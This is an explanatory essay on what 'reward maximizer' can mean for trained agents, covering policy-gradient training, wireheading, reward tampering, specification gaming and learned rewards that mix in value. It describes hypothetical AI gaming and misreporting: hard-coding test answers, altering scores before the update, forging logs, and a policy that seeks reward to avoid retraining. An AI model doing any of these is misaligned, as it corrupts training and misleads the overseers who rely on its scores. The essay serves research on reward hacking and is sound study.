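# What "reward maximizer" can mean when said of a trained agent

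## Find where reward is computed, stored and used in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by numerical scores called rewards. The claim that agents trained on reward will seize their reward seems to contradict the claim that reward is not what trained agents pursue. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) warns of something close to the first, that an agent will often have reason to tamper with the process that produces its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues for the second. Whether the two claims conflict depends on what "reward" refers to in each and on what the number does once computed, which a reader can work out by following one reward through one step of training.

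In the opening chapter of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the subject as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and they add that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward over the long run. They also use "reinforcement learning" to name a problem, a class of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and they attribute many confusions to mixing up the problem with the methods. "Maximize reward" states the problem. Applying a method to that problem produces a trained system, but the definition doesn't specify what goal, if any, that system has.

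### One score, from program to log

A language model that is learning to write code might be prompted for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model writes the program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *policy* is the network that turns the prompt and the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines a policy more generally as a mapping from states to probabilities of selecting each action. An *episode* is a sequence of actions that are scored together. Here it runs from the first token to the end of the program, and in a board game it would be one full game.

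After the model finishes its answer, other software tests it. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a script extracts the Python code from the answer and runs it against the problem's unit tests, which are small checks that compare the program's output with the correct output. The code runs in an isolated process with a limit of 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. Meta separated the tests further from the model when it trained the coding model described in *CWM* (2025), running them on remote machines through an internal code-execution service.

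The *grader* is whatever carries out the scoring, and the *reward function* is the procedure that assigns the number. The same program can get quite different rewards from different reward functions. Suppose a mistake with repeated numbers makes the program fail one test in four. A reward function that returns the share of tests passed gives it 0.75, and an all-or-nothing one gives it 0. Meta's gives it −1, and would also give −1 to a flawless program if the answer contained two code blocks instead of one. In Meta's training, the reward for a correct answer also fell gradually from 1 towards −1 as the answer ran past a soft limit, which was initially 8,000 tokens.

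Designers choose among such rules partly by trial. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models under the all-or-nothing rule and under the partial-credit rule. The results were nearly the same. In their main comparison, the models solved 40.6% and 40.9% of held-out problems with a single program. They also found that partial credit can reinforce brute-force programs that pass many tests, while marking down nearly correct ones that need a small fix. So a reward function can rank programs in an order programmers would reject, even if it is dense, easy to compute and seems sensible.

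Tests can grade code, but they mostly don't exist for essays or advice, which need another kind of grader. *RL in the Wild* (2025) sorts the usual choices into fixed rules, a trained reward model, and a stronger language model that acts as judge. A *reward model* is a neural network whose output serves as the score. The common kind learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It then takes a prompt and an answer written by the network being trained, and returns a single number, which is the reward.

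The reward must then reach the part of the system that updates the model. *DORA* (2026), which describes a large training system, divides each step into three stages: sampling responses from the current policy, computing their rewards, and training the model. These stages often run on different machines. Meta's worker machines generated attempts and sent them in batches through a queue to trainer machines, which sent back new weights after every four updates. In *Laminar* (2025), a similar system, a separate process called the "experience buffer" stores finished attempts on an ordinary CPU machine until the trainer draws a batch.

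Between the test run and the weight change, the score is stored in a data structure and usually also in a log that engineers watch. Someone who changed the entry in the data structure before the trainer read it would change what the model learns, but changing the log afterwards would affect only the graphs that engineers see.

### From score to return to weights

The trainer first turns rewards into a *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given action onward:

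G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward immediately after the action, r₁ is the next reward, and so on. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the return. Language model training usually doesn't discount rewards. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives γ = 1 as the practice, because the goal is to improve the whole answer rather than any one token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that, without discounting, the return at every token equals the final score if the only reward comes at the end. If the second-largest function passes, each of its tokens has a return of 1, including the closing bracket.

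The return then enters the *policy-gradient update*, which in its plainest form is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the model's weights and α for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a it actually took in situation s. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is a direction: the way to shift the weights so that this action becomes more likely next time. In words: find the change that would make the model more inclined to do what it just did, and apply that change in proportion to the return.

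The formula comes from trying to raise J, the average return over all the attempts the policy might make. The gradient of J equals the average, over attempts, of the return multiplied by ∇ log (probability of the attempt). That probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. The trainer therefore needs only the grader's score, not a model of the grader or a derivative of the test code, so the grader can be a unit test, a neural network or a human rater.

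In a toy case, the policy chooses between two whole programs, a correct one (A) and an incorrect one (B). A single weight determines the odds, A starts with a probability of 20%, and α is 1.

- The policy produces A and the return is 1. The update shifts the weight in A's favor, and A's probability rises to about 36%.
- The policy produces B and the return is 0. The update multiplies the direction by zero, and A stays at 20%.
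- The policy produces B under a rule like Meta's, so the return is −1. The update now pushes away from B, and A rises to about 23%.

Working systems have the model attempt each problem several times and subtract a baseline from each score. One of the two algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, reinforce leave-one-out, uses the average score of the *other* attempts. If one attempt in four passes, the success enters the update as 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure as 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. With this baseline, a score of 0 now makes its program less likely. If all four pass, each enters as 1 − 1 = 0 and the model does not change. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* deals with such ties by drawing attempts until the scores differ, up to a limit of eight.

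Adding 100 points to every score would leave this update unchanged, because the baseline would also rise by 100. A perfect score on a problem that the model always solves has no effect either. Both results would be strange if reward were something the model accumulated, as the everyday sense of the word suggests, but they are normal for a multiplier that compares attempts with one another.

### What the policy observes

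In this update, the training software applies the reward as a factor, and the policy does not need to observe it. Later arguments depend on this fact. In the code in Lambert's textbook, one line adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the next multiplies that sum by the score (after subtracting the baseline) and flips the sign, and a third computes the gradient. The score goes into the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and not into the network's input. The policy also could not have used the score while writing the program, because the score did not exist until the program was finished.

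Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes training from the model's side. The model acts, the episode ends, and the next one begins with slightly different weights and no memory of the last. Ringer compares this to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds from those that do, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. The comparison is right that the model is never given the reward. It is less accurate about how the model changes, since gradient training adjusts one network along a computed direction rather than selecting among many finished ones.

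Although an agent need never observe its reward, some agents do receive it as an input. Everitt and colleagues define observed reward as both the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. In Kumar, Uesato and colleagues' *REALab* (2020), a simulated world from DeepMind, the agent reads its reward from the positions of blocks that it can also push. For language models, the software interface in *CWM* allows observations to include the latest reward, and its competitive-programming environment can let a model try again after reading which tests it failed. In the main training run, however, Meta allowed only one attempt per problem in that environment, so the model had no later turn in which to read the results.

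Other agents *plan* with reward. Sutton and Barto distinguish model-free methods, which learn by trial and error, from model-based ones, which use a model of the environment to predict the next state and reward, then compare possible futures before acting. Given the coding problem, a planner would consider several programs, predict each one's test score and submit the one with the highest prediction. The planner uses predicted reward to choose its action, whereas the policy-gradient learner uses reward only to update its policy after acting. Both may write the same program and earn the same score, so high scores alone don't show which mechanism an agent uses.

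This distinction is less clear for language models than for the small agents in textbooks. A model that has never received its reward as an input may still hold beliefs about how graders work, drawn from its training text or the task at hand. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that represent their grader and act on what they believe it rewards. Sutton and Barto also allow for such knowledge: an agent often knows a lot about how its rewards are produced, and the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, not what it knows. The fact that reward is a multiplier in training therefore defeats the quick argument that a model wants reward because it keeps being given some, but it does not show that a policy cannot come to care about reward in another way.

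### Where "wireheading" comes from

The idea of an agent that seizes its reward predates this software. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), the discovery began when Olds placed a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through the electrode. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Later tests used an operant chamber, a box in which an animal can work a lever to produce a result. Everitt and colleagues summarize the outcome by saying that the rats soon became so addicted to pressing the lever that they forgot to eat and sleep.

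In a machine, *wireheading* means raising its own reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing the task. Sutton and Barto's formalism rules this out by convention. They always place the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Remote test machines and isolated processes are meant to enforce this separation on actual hardware, but they can fail. Kumar and colleagues built their simulated world because the usual formalism cannot represent that failure.

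In the coding example, the equivalent of the rat's lever would be a program that makes the test software report a pass whatever the function returns. The trainer would then receive a 1 and multiply by it, just as it would for a correct function, because the update doesn't depend on how the number arose. Unlike the current, which ran into the brain of the rat that pressed the lever, the 1 goes to the trainer, after the program is written. A policy has to produce such a program at least once, by accident or because it was already disposed to, before any update can make such programs more common.

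## Decide which of four quantities is meant

An agent that forces the test software to report a pass has maximized its reward in one sense, because it receives a 1. Untampered tests might have given the same program 0.2. The engineers' log may hold either number, depending on where the logging software copies it from. And the program is useless to the person who asked for the second-largest number in a list. People call all four of these "the reward", or what the agent is "really" after, but an agent that maximizes one can do very badly on the other three.

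### The four as objectives

An objective is a number that depends on the policy, and a maximizer is an agent that makes that number as large as it can. In the formulas below, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, γ is the discount factor, Σ sums over the steps of an episode, and E[…] is the average over the episodes the policy might produce.

- Delivered reward: E[Σ γᵗ·dₜ], where dₜ is the number that physically reaches the learning update for step t. Its maximizer acts so that the trainer receives the largest possible numbers, however they arose.
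- Stored reward: E[Σ γᵗ·mₜ], where mₜ is the number that some particular memory location, log or register holds for step t. Its maximizer acts so that this record reads as high as possible.
- Training return: E[Σ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R is the reward function as the designers set it up, and sₜ and aₜ are what really happened. Its maximizer acts so that the original grader, working normally, would score its conduct as highly as possible.
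- Intended objective: E[U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)], where U measures how well the whole course of events serves the designers' purpose. Its maximizer does what the designers wanted, as well as it can.

U is a function of the whole history because how well a purpose is achieved need not be a sum of values for each step. Designers need R because usually nobody has written U down.

Delivered and stored reward are physical facts that an engineer with access to the machines could read off. Training return is the result of a calculation that anyone can apply to an agent's conduct, even if no grader was running at the time. Everitt and colleagues model agents that keep learning in the same environment where the reward process runs, and they leave other cases to later work. By contrast, a deployed model whose weights no longer change has no delivered reward, though its programs would still pass or fail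 the original tests. Someone who says that such a model "maximizes reward" must mean either something like training return or something about what the model believes about its situation.

### Observed and intended reward

Everitt and colleagues work with a two-way distinction. They write reward as R(S; Θ), a function of the state of the world S and of a parameter Θ that fixes which reward function is at work. Then

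observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: R*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Both formulas score the same state. Observed reward uses the function as implemented at time t, and intended reward uses the function that would encourage the intended task. An agent can therefore raise its observed reward by changing the world (Sₜ) or by changing the function that scores it (Θₜ). Only changes to the world can affect the intended reward. In the paper's gridworld of rocks and diamonds, an agent can change the function by stepping on a tile that flips the sign of a reward.

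Observed reward corresponds to delivered reward, and intended reward to the intended objective, at least where the purpose breaks down into steps. Training return falls between them. It applies the reward function as first installed to the real state, R(Sₜ; Θ₁), so rewriting the function later adds nothing to it. Everitt and colleagues base several of their safer designs on a similar quantity, in which an agent choosing at time k judges all future states by the function in force at time k. This replaces Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which an agent may be able to raise by rewriting its reward function, with Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which a rewrite can't directly raise.

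Graders also depend on their inputs. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination, and it stops driving. The reward function's code is unchanged, and it correctly gives full reward for the position it receives. The car has a low training return only if we score its actual position, as if the sensors as well as the code worked as intended.

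Designers may also revise a grader, for example to repair a bad test. After an authorized repair, it makes sense to compute training return with the repaired function. Everitt and colleagues handle this by listing the conditions under which the user hopes the implemented function will match the intended one, typically that the agent leaves alone both the code and the feedback that trains it. Tampering is influence that makes one of those conditions fail, so nobody can identify it from the mechanics alone. Someone must first specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the agent may do to it.

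### Four acts, four winners

A coding agent faces ten tests, and the reward function returns the share that its program passes. One test expects a wrong answer. The software runs the tests, logs the score, passes it to the trainer and then updates the weights. The agent has enough access to the machine to interfere at several points. Each episode has a single reward at the end, so every sum in the formulas reduces to one number.

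| Act | Delivered reward | Stored reward (log) | Training return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write a correct program, which fails the faulty test | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B. Hard-code the answers that the tests expect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Leave the work unfinished and edit the log after the update | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D. Leave the work unfinished and alter the score after logging but before the update | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

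The delivered-reward maximizer alters the score on its way to the trainer (D). The stored-reward maximizer edits the log (C). The training-return maximizer hard-codes the answers (B), and only the maximizer of the intended objective writes the correct program (A).

Hard-coding scores higher than the correct program on the original tests because a program that repeats the expected answers also passes the faulty test. This is specification gaming, since the grader worked exactly as its designers built it to, whereas altering the score is reward tampering. Calling both "reward hacking" obscures the fact that they come from different objectives. A training-return maximizer with full access to the score in transit would not alter it, because the original function still gives the unfinished program 0.2.

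Editing the log looks like the classic picture of a machine seizing its own reward counter, but it comes too late to change the update. If the same policy also produced some programs that scored 0.9, a trainer that compares attempts would make the log-editing attempt *less* likely in future. Any argument that training strengthens tampering has to be about delivered reward, then, unless the edited log gets back into training by some other route. (It could. Engineers who choose which version of a model to keep by looking at their graphs would be choosing partly on the forged number.)

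The agent may not be sure that altering the score (D) will work. If D succeeds with probability p and otherwise scores 0, its expected delivered reward is 100·p. Hard-coding reliably delivers 1, so the delivered-reward maximizer chooses D once p exceeds 1%. At p = 2%, it chooses D even though D fails 49 times in 50. The other three maximizers never choose D, because it brings at most 0.2 in training return, at most 0.2 in the log, and no intended value.

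The 1% is the ratio of the best safe option to the forged score, so it moves when either changes:

- If the largest number the agent can insert is 10, the threshold is 10%.
- If a failed attempt brings −100 instead of 0, the agent needs 100·p − 100·(1 − p) > 1, which puts the threshold at 50.5%.
- If the trainer cuts every score off at 1 before using it, altering the score is worth at most p, and no probability makes it better than hard-coding.

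In the last case the delivered-reward maximizer behaves like a training-return maximizer, though its objective hasn't changed. The relevant p is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that doesn't know the score can be altered effectively sets p to zero and will hard-code the answers, like the training-return maximizer. One attempt to alter the score is therefore fairly strong evidence about what an agent maximizes, if it maximizes anything. The absence of any attempt is weak evidence unless the observer has reason to think the agent put p above 1%.

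### Why ordinary training does not separate them

If the agent loses access to the score and the log, it can no longer perform acts C and D, and the maximizers of delivered reward, stored reward and training return all hard-code the answers. If the tests are also kept secret, there are no expected answers to copy, and all four maximizers write the correct program. Repairing the faulty test gives the correct program a score of 1 on every measure.

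The four formulas give the same number for every policy if three conditions hold for everything the agent could do. First, nobody alters the score in transit, so dₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ). Second, the record is accurate, so mₜ equals the same number. Third, the reward function captures the designers' purpose, so the sum of R equals U. Even if the formulas differ by a positive constant factor, or by an amount that is the same for every policy, they still have the same best policy.

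The field has usually taken these conditions for granted. Kumar and colleagues' "secure feedback assumption" is that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. They note that researchers also standardly assume that the specified task fully captures the user's preferences. Their own simulator drops the first assumption and keeps the second. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of "a received scalar signal". By the textbook's convention, the agent cannot alter the reward computation at will, so the number received is always the number computed. Sutton and Barto therefore had no need to say whether they meant delivered or computed reward, and it's a mistake to infer from the word "received" that an ideal learner would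 tamper.

Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes with an accurate grader that it cannot tamper with. In every episode, all four quantities have the same value, so all four objectives fit the data perfectly, and a high score at the end of training is compatible with any of them. Another million episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the objectives differ only over acts that never occur in the data. If the trained network has one of these objectives, which one it has must depend on how it generalizes from the episodes or on what it learned before them.

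Readers also need to know which number a published result reports. Kumar and colleagues distinguish two uses of reward in standard setups. Researchers use it as *evaluation*, to measure how well a policy performs the task, and the agent learns from it as *feedback*. The environment's designer sets the evaluation, which the agent cannot influence. The agent's designer chooses the feedback, which might include extra rewards or demonstrations of the task, and in a real system the agent may be able to influence it. A graph of rising "reward" could show either. If it shows feedback that the agent can tamper with, the line could rise while performance on the task falls.

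### When delivered and stored reward are the same thing

Many authors don't distinguish the number that reaches the update from the number in a register. The blog post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* defines wireheading as tampering directly with the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm, and gives "setting the reward register" as an example. REALab similarly treats the two numbers as the same, since its agents learn from the values they read from physical registers.

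This is harmless when the update reads its number from that register and any change to the register comes before the read. Then mₜ = dₜ, and an agent that raises one also raises the other. It causes trouble when the record is a copy, as the log is in the example, or when the change comes after the read. If changing this number would change the weights, the claim is about delivered reward, whatever the author calls it. If not, arguments about what training reinforces don't apply to it directly.

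*Clarifying wireheading terminology* also distinguishes wireheading from specification gaming, from tampering with the reward function's inputs, and from changing the function itself. By these definitions, hard-coding the tests is specification gaming, and altering the score on its way to the trainer is wireheading. Editing the log afterwards fits none of the categories, though a newspaper would very likely say that the AI had hacked its reward. The post adds that wireheading is about as close as an agent can get to a reward-maximizing policy when it is part of the world it acts on. That seems right for delivered reward but, as the table shows, is wrong for the other three quantities.

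### A person as the grader

Training return is harder to determine when the grader is a person. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. The system has not changed the rater's judgment, so the high score comes from the original grader working normally. Training return is therefore high and intended value is low, as with the hard-coded program.

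They worry more about a system that changes the rater. A content recommender can maximize engagement by influencing users' preferences and mood. By the definition above, training return should use the ratings the rater would have given before that influence. Kumar and colleagues do the same in their example of an automated personal assistant, where the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to idealized preferences "prior to any manipulation". If the assistant makes its user easier to please by getting them addicted to games, it has corrupted its feedback, and the higher ratings don't count as success.

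The distinction between specification gaming and tampering is clear enough in symbols but hard to apply to human graders. If the grader is a test script, an engineer can rerun the original file and see whether the score changes, but nobody can restore a human rater to their earlier state and ask for a second score. Any summary also influences the person who reads it, so drawing the line is partly a judgment about how much persuasion is fair.

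### How the reward function departs from intent

Training return and the intended objective can differ without any tampering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this gap formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy reward function "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward function. The ten tests fail this condition because moving from the correct program to the hard-coded one raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the intended value from 1 to 0. They use "true reward" to mean the intended objective, but elsewhere the phrase can mean the score from an untampered grader, so its meaning needs checking each time.

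A faulty test is an accident that someone can repair, but other gaps arise from the sensible-looking habit of rewarding progress as well as success. Sutton and Barto warn against this habit in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They say a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them but lose the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a little of this kind of reward can ruin the outcome.

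The example has three states. In the "common state", the agent receives a reward of 0 per step. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Success takes it to the "instrumental goal", where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

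With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. No policy does better. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the reward function is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives +5 instead of −1. The designers might have added this as encouragement, since an agent has to pass through that state to reach the prize. A round trip now earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the function it was given therefore stops one move short of the prize and stays there, which is the worst possible behavior by the human's standard.

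The +5 at the instrumental goal is well above what it takes for the agent to stop there. The appendix to the longer, earlier version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the exact condition. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 is enough, which is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal. The threshold is this low because staying only has to yield more than the average reward over a cycle that the agent spends almost entirely waiting.

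To state the result in general, Marklund and colleagues use the *value* of a state, which is roughly how much reward lies ahead of it under the best policy, compared with the average. The instrumental goal has a poor reward and a high value. They say that a reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V

where r is the human's reward and V the value. At β = 0 the function is correct, and at β = 1 it pays for promising situations as though they were results. Their main theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the optimal policy under r̂ earns −1 per step by the human's standard, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a β of just over 2% suffices.

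The order of those conditions matters. One first fixes the degree of conflation, then finds an environment extreme enough to make it fatal. The proof in the longer version takes ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so a β of 1% requires a terminal reward of more than 90,000. These bounds are looser than they need to be, but it is true that the smaller the error in the reward function, the larger and rarer the terminal reward must be for the error to do this much damage. In a milder environment, the same small error may do no harm.

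### Why reward functions learned from people mix in value

A designer could choose not to reward progress, but this is harder when the reward model is learned from human choices, because people choose with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. In that case, an assistant that takes her choice as a sign of taste will cook more vegetables, when healthier ice cream would have suited her better.

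*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example of training data in which people compare two short clips of a robot in a grid where only the top right corner earns a reward. The robot doesn't reach the corner in either clip, so both have a total reward of zero, yet a person will prefer the clip in which it moves towards the corner. The usual learning method assumes that people's choices depend only on the reward inside each clip, so to account for the preference, it has to assign reward to getting closer.

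Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward function can equal the value function plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1. They assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point, and that the comparisons are unlimited and link up all the states. The shared starting point cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states, and the learner records that difference as reward. In the three-state example, the environment then no longer has to be extreme for the agent to stop at the instrumental goal. When ε = 1/100, M only has to exceed about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned function mixes reward and value.

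Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the final reward only once, but it can reach the top rung repeatedly. The trained agent stayed on the top rung. In a video of the run, the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder. This fits the explanation, but one video can't rule out others. In *Private Eye*, the agent shuffled left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a different fault, a learned function that seems to reward nearly catching the suspect.

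Hand-written rewards have produced similar failures. The same paper describes a boat-racing agent that kept circling through a few targets and never finished its lap, and a bicycle-riding agent that earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles around it.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for rewarding progress without changing how policies rank. They also discuss work by Knox and colleagues (2024), in which the learned function captures how good an *action* is compared with the best one available, instead of how promising a *state* is. If that function is exact, the best policies remain best, but Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when it was only approximate. So whether the learned function is safe to use as a reward depends a good deal on what people's choices express and how precisely a network can learn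 it.

Marklund and colleagues prove the result about slight conflation only for their three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They suggest two warning signs for other cases: high-reward states that an agent cannot visit often, and low-reward states with high value where it can linger. An agent that writes one program and stops cannot linger in any state. A coding agent that works over many turns might, if it earned 0.1 every time a failing test began to pass, because it could break and repair the same test repeatedly. Its delivered reward, its log and its training return would all be excellent, and an engineer checking for tampering would find none.

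## Decide what does the maximizing, and in what manner

A coding agent that receives a reward of 0.1 each time a failing test begins to pass might break and repair the same test all day. An observer may well say that it "maximizes reward". Even if "reward" here means training return, that leaves open what is doing the maximizing. It could be the software that adjusts the weights, the network that writes the code, or a goal somewhere inside the network. It could even be the engineers, who would probably have dropped the training method if the scores had stayed low.

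### Four candidates

The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes the weights, such as the policy-gradient update. The *policy* is the network with its current weights. Textbooks use "agent" for both together, which does little harm while the system is learning. Once a company deploys the model with fixed weights, the algorithm no longer runs, so only the policy could be maximizing anything. One commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* avoids the ambiguity by referring to the optimization target of the algorithm or of the policy, never of the "RL agent".

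A policy may also contain a *represented goal*, an internal description of some outcome that it uses to compare possible actions. A chess program that searches ahead for checkmate has one because its programmers wrote it in. A trained network might acquire one, or it might consist of many habits, each triggered by particular situations. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned policy that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own, and the *base optimizer* is the algorithm that produced it. The type of algorithm doesn't determine which kind of policy it produces. For example, a policy-gradient method does no planning, but it can train a network that plans, possibly for something other than reward.

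The researchers are the most straightforward maximizers of the four. They want high scores, know what a score is, and discard methods that don't produce them. Li and colleagues, for instance, judged their two reward rules by the share of held-out problems that the trained models solved. Researchers also want more than high scores, since a hand-written program can play a single Atari game well without interesting anyone who studies learning. And the score they watch is usually an evaluation score, which may differ from the reward used in training.

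These choices put pressure on algorithms directly and on policies indirectly. A team that wants a record keeps changing its method until the policies score very high, while a team that only needs some policies to study can stop much earlier. The record-seeking team's policies might therefore look more like reward maximizers. This is a guess, and people who have considered it disagree about whether the pressure is strong enough to produce a policy that cares about reward.

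### When an algorithm optimizes something

An algorithm has no wishes, so "the algorithm optimizes X" needs a meaning that doesn't refer to wishes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues give two such meanings in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They state both for *approval*, a number that expresses how much a supervisor favors an action after considering its long-term consequences.

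- *Convergence incentives* concern where the policy ends up. An algorithm incentivizes a policy π if the sequence of policies it produces tends to π with probability 1. The incentives are "aligned" if π also has the highest possible expected approval in every situation.
- *Update incentives* concern the direction of each step. They are aligned if R(θ̄ₜ₊₁) ≥ R(θₜ) in every situation and at every step t. Here R(θ) is the average approval of the actions that a policy with weights θ would choose in that situation, and θ̄ₜ₊₁ is the average of the weights that the next update might produce.

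These definitions extend from approval to any quantity X. An algorithm optimizes X in the limit if its policies converge to one that maximizes X, and it optimizes X locally if its average update never lowers expected X. An algorithm may have one property without a proof of the other. Uesato and colleagues could not prove convergence for their policy-gradient method in practical cases, because neural network training can settle on a suboptimal policy.

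Swapping the quantity can also change the answer. When an agent can inflate its feedback, a standard algorithm treats the inflated number as the reward. As Uesato and colleagues point out, the resulting policy then counts as a success from the learning algorithm's side and may be a failure from the designer's. In the vocabulary of the four quantities, the algorithm optimizes delivered reward, and it can go on doing so while the intended objective suffers. (They propose decoupled approval as a remedy for this.)

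### A target for the algorithm and none for the policy

Suppose a policy presses one of two buttons. It has a single weight θ and presses the left button with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it presses each button half the time. The left button gives a reward of 1, the right button gives 0, and the learning rate is 1.

At θ = 0 this policy has no preference about the buttons, let alone about reward. It has no inputs, memory or predictions, and amounts to a coin toss. The algorithm nevertheless pushes it toward the left button from the first step:

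- If the policy presses left, the update raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of left to about 62%.
- If the policy presses right, the reward of 0 leaves θ where it was.
- The average new weight is 0.25, at which the probability of left is about 56%.

Expected reward thus rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and by the same calculation it rises at every later step. As training continues, θ never falls and the probability of left tends to 1. The algorithm optimizes reward by both definitions.

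The definition of update incentives refers to the average update because single updates can go the wrong way. If the left button gave a reward of 2 and the right button gave a reward of 1, pressing the right button would move θ by −0.5, toward the worse option. Pressing the left button would move it by +1, so the average move would still be +0.25.

Suppose the original policy has trained until it presses left 99% of the time. The engineers then freeze its weights and move the reward to the right button. The policy keeps pressing left 99% of the time and gets almost no reward. If the engineers leave training on instead, the first press of the right button lowers the probability of left from 99% to about 97%, and further updates keep lowering it until the policy nearly always presses right. The algorithm pushed toward reward before and after the change, while the policy only had a tendency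 to press a certain button.

Neither definition predicts that the policy will learn the behavior within a given training run. If the policy had started with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing left, the algorithm would still push toward left on average, but by about a millionth per step. A run of a few thousand presses would almost certainly change nothing. Uesato and colleagues say their notion of convergence does not cover questions of exploration and generalization, which are often what people are arguing about when they ask what a trained agent will do.

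### Five things "maximizes reward" can say about a policy

Even when "reward maximizer" refers to the policy, it can describe anything from the policy's results to its motives. Each row of the table gives a manner of maximizing, what must be true of the policy, and a version of the button-presser that fits.

| Manner | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains much reward | Its return is high | Presses left out of habit while left pays |
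| Chooses as if for reward | Its choices go where the reward goes, even at the expense of the task | Presses whichever button has a lit lamp, where the lamp marks the paying button |
| Is guided by a representation of reward | It has beliefs about what earns reward, and different beliefs would change its behavior | Reads that the right button now pays, and switches |
| Wants reward terminally | It seeks reward for its own sake | Switches, and would do so even if nothing else followed from the payment |
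| Wants reward instrumentally | It seeks reward as a means to something else | Switches because it expects engineers to retrain it if it scores badly |

The policy that follows the lamp needs no concept of reward. Its choices track reward as long as the lamp is accurate, so an observer who never saw the lamp fail could easily conclude that the policy wants reward. Conversely, a policy that does want reward may get very little of it if its beliefs about the buttons are false.

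### Reward optimizers and reward-seekers

The term "reward optimizer" comes from *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner applies it to an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner adds that such an agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or run a search aimed at it. The definition is about the agent's choices, so it belongs with choosing as if for reward.

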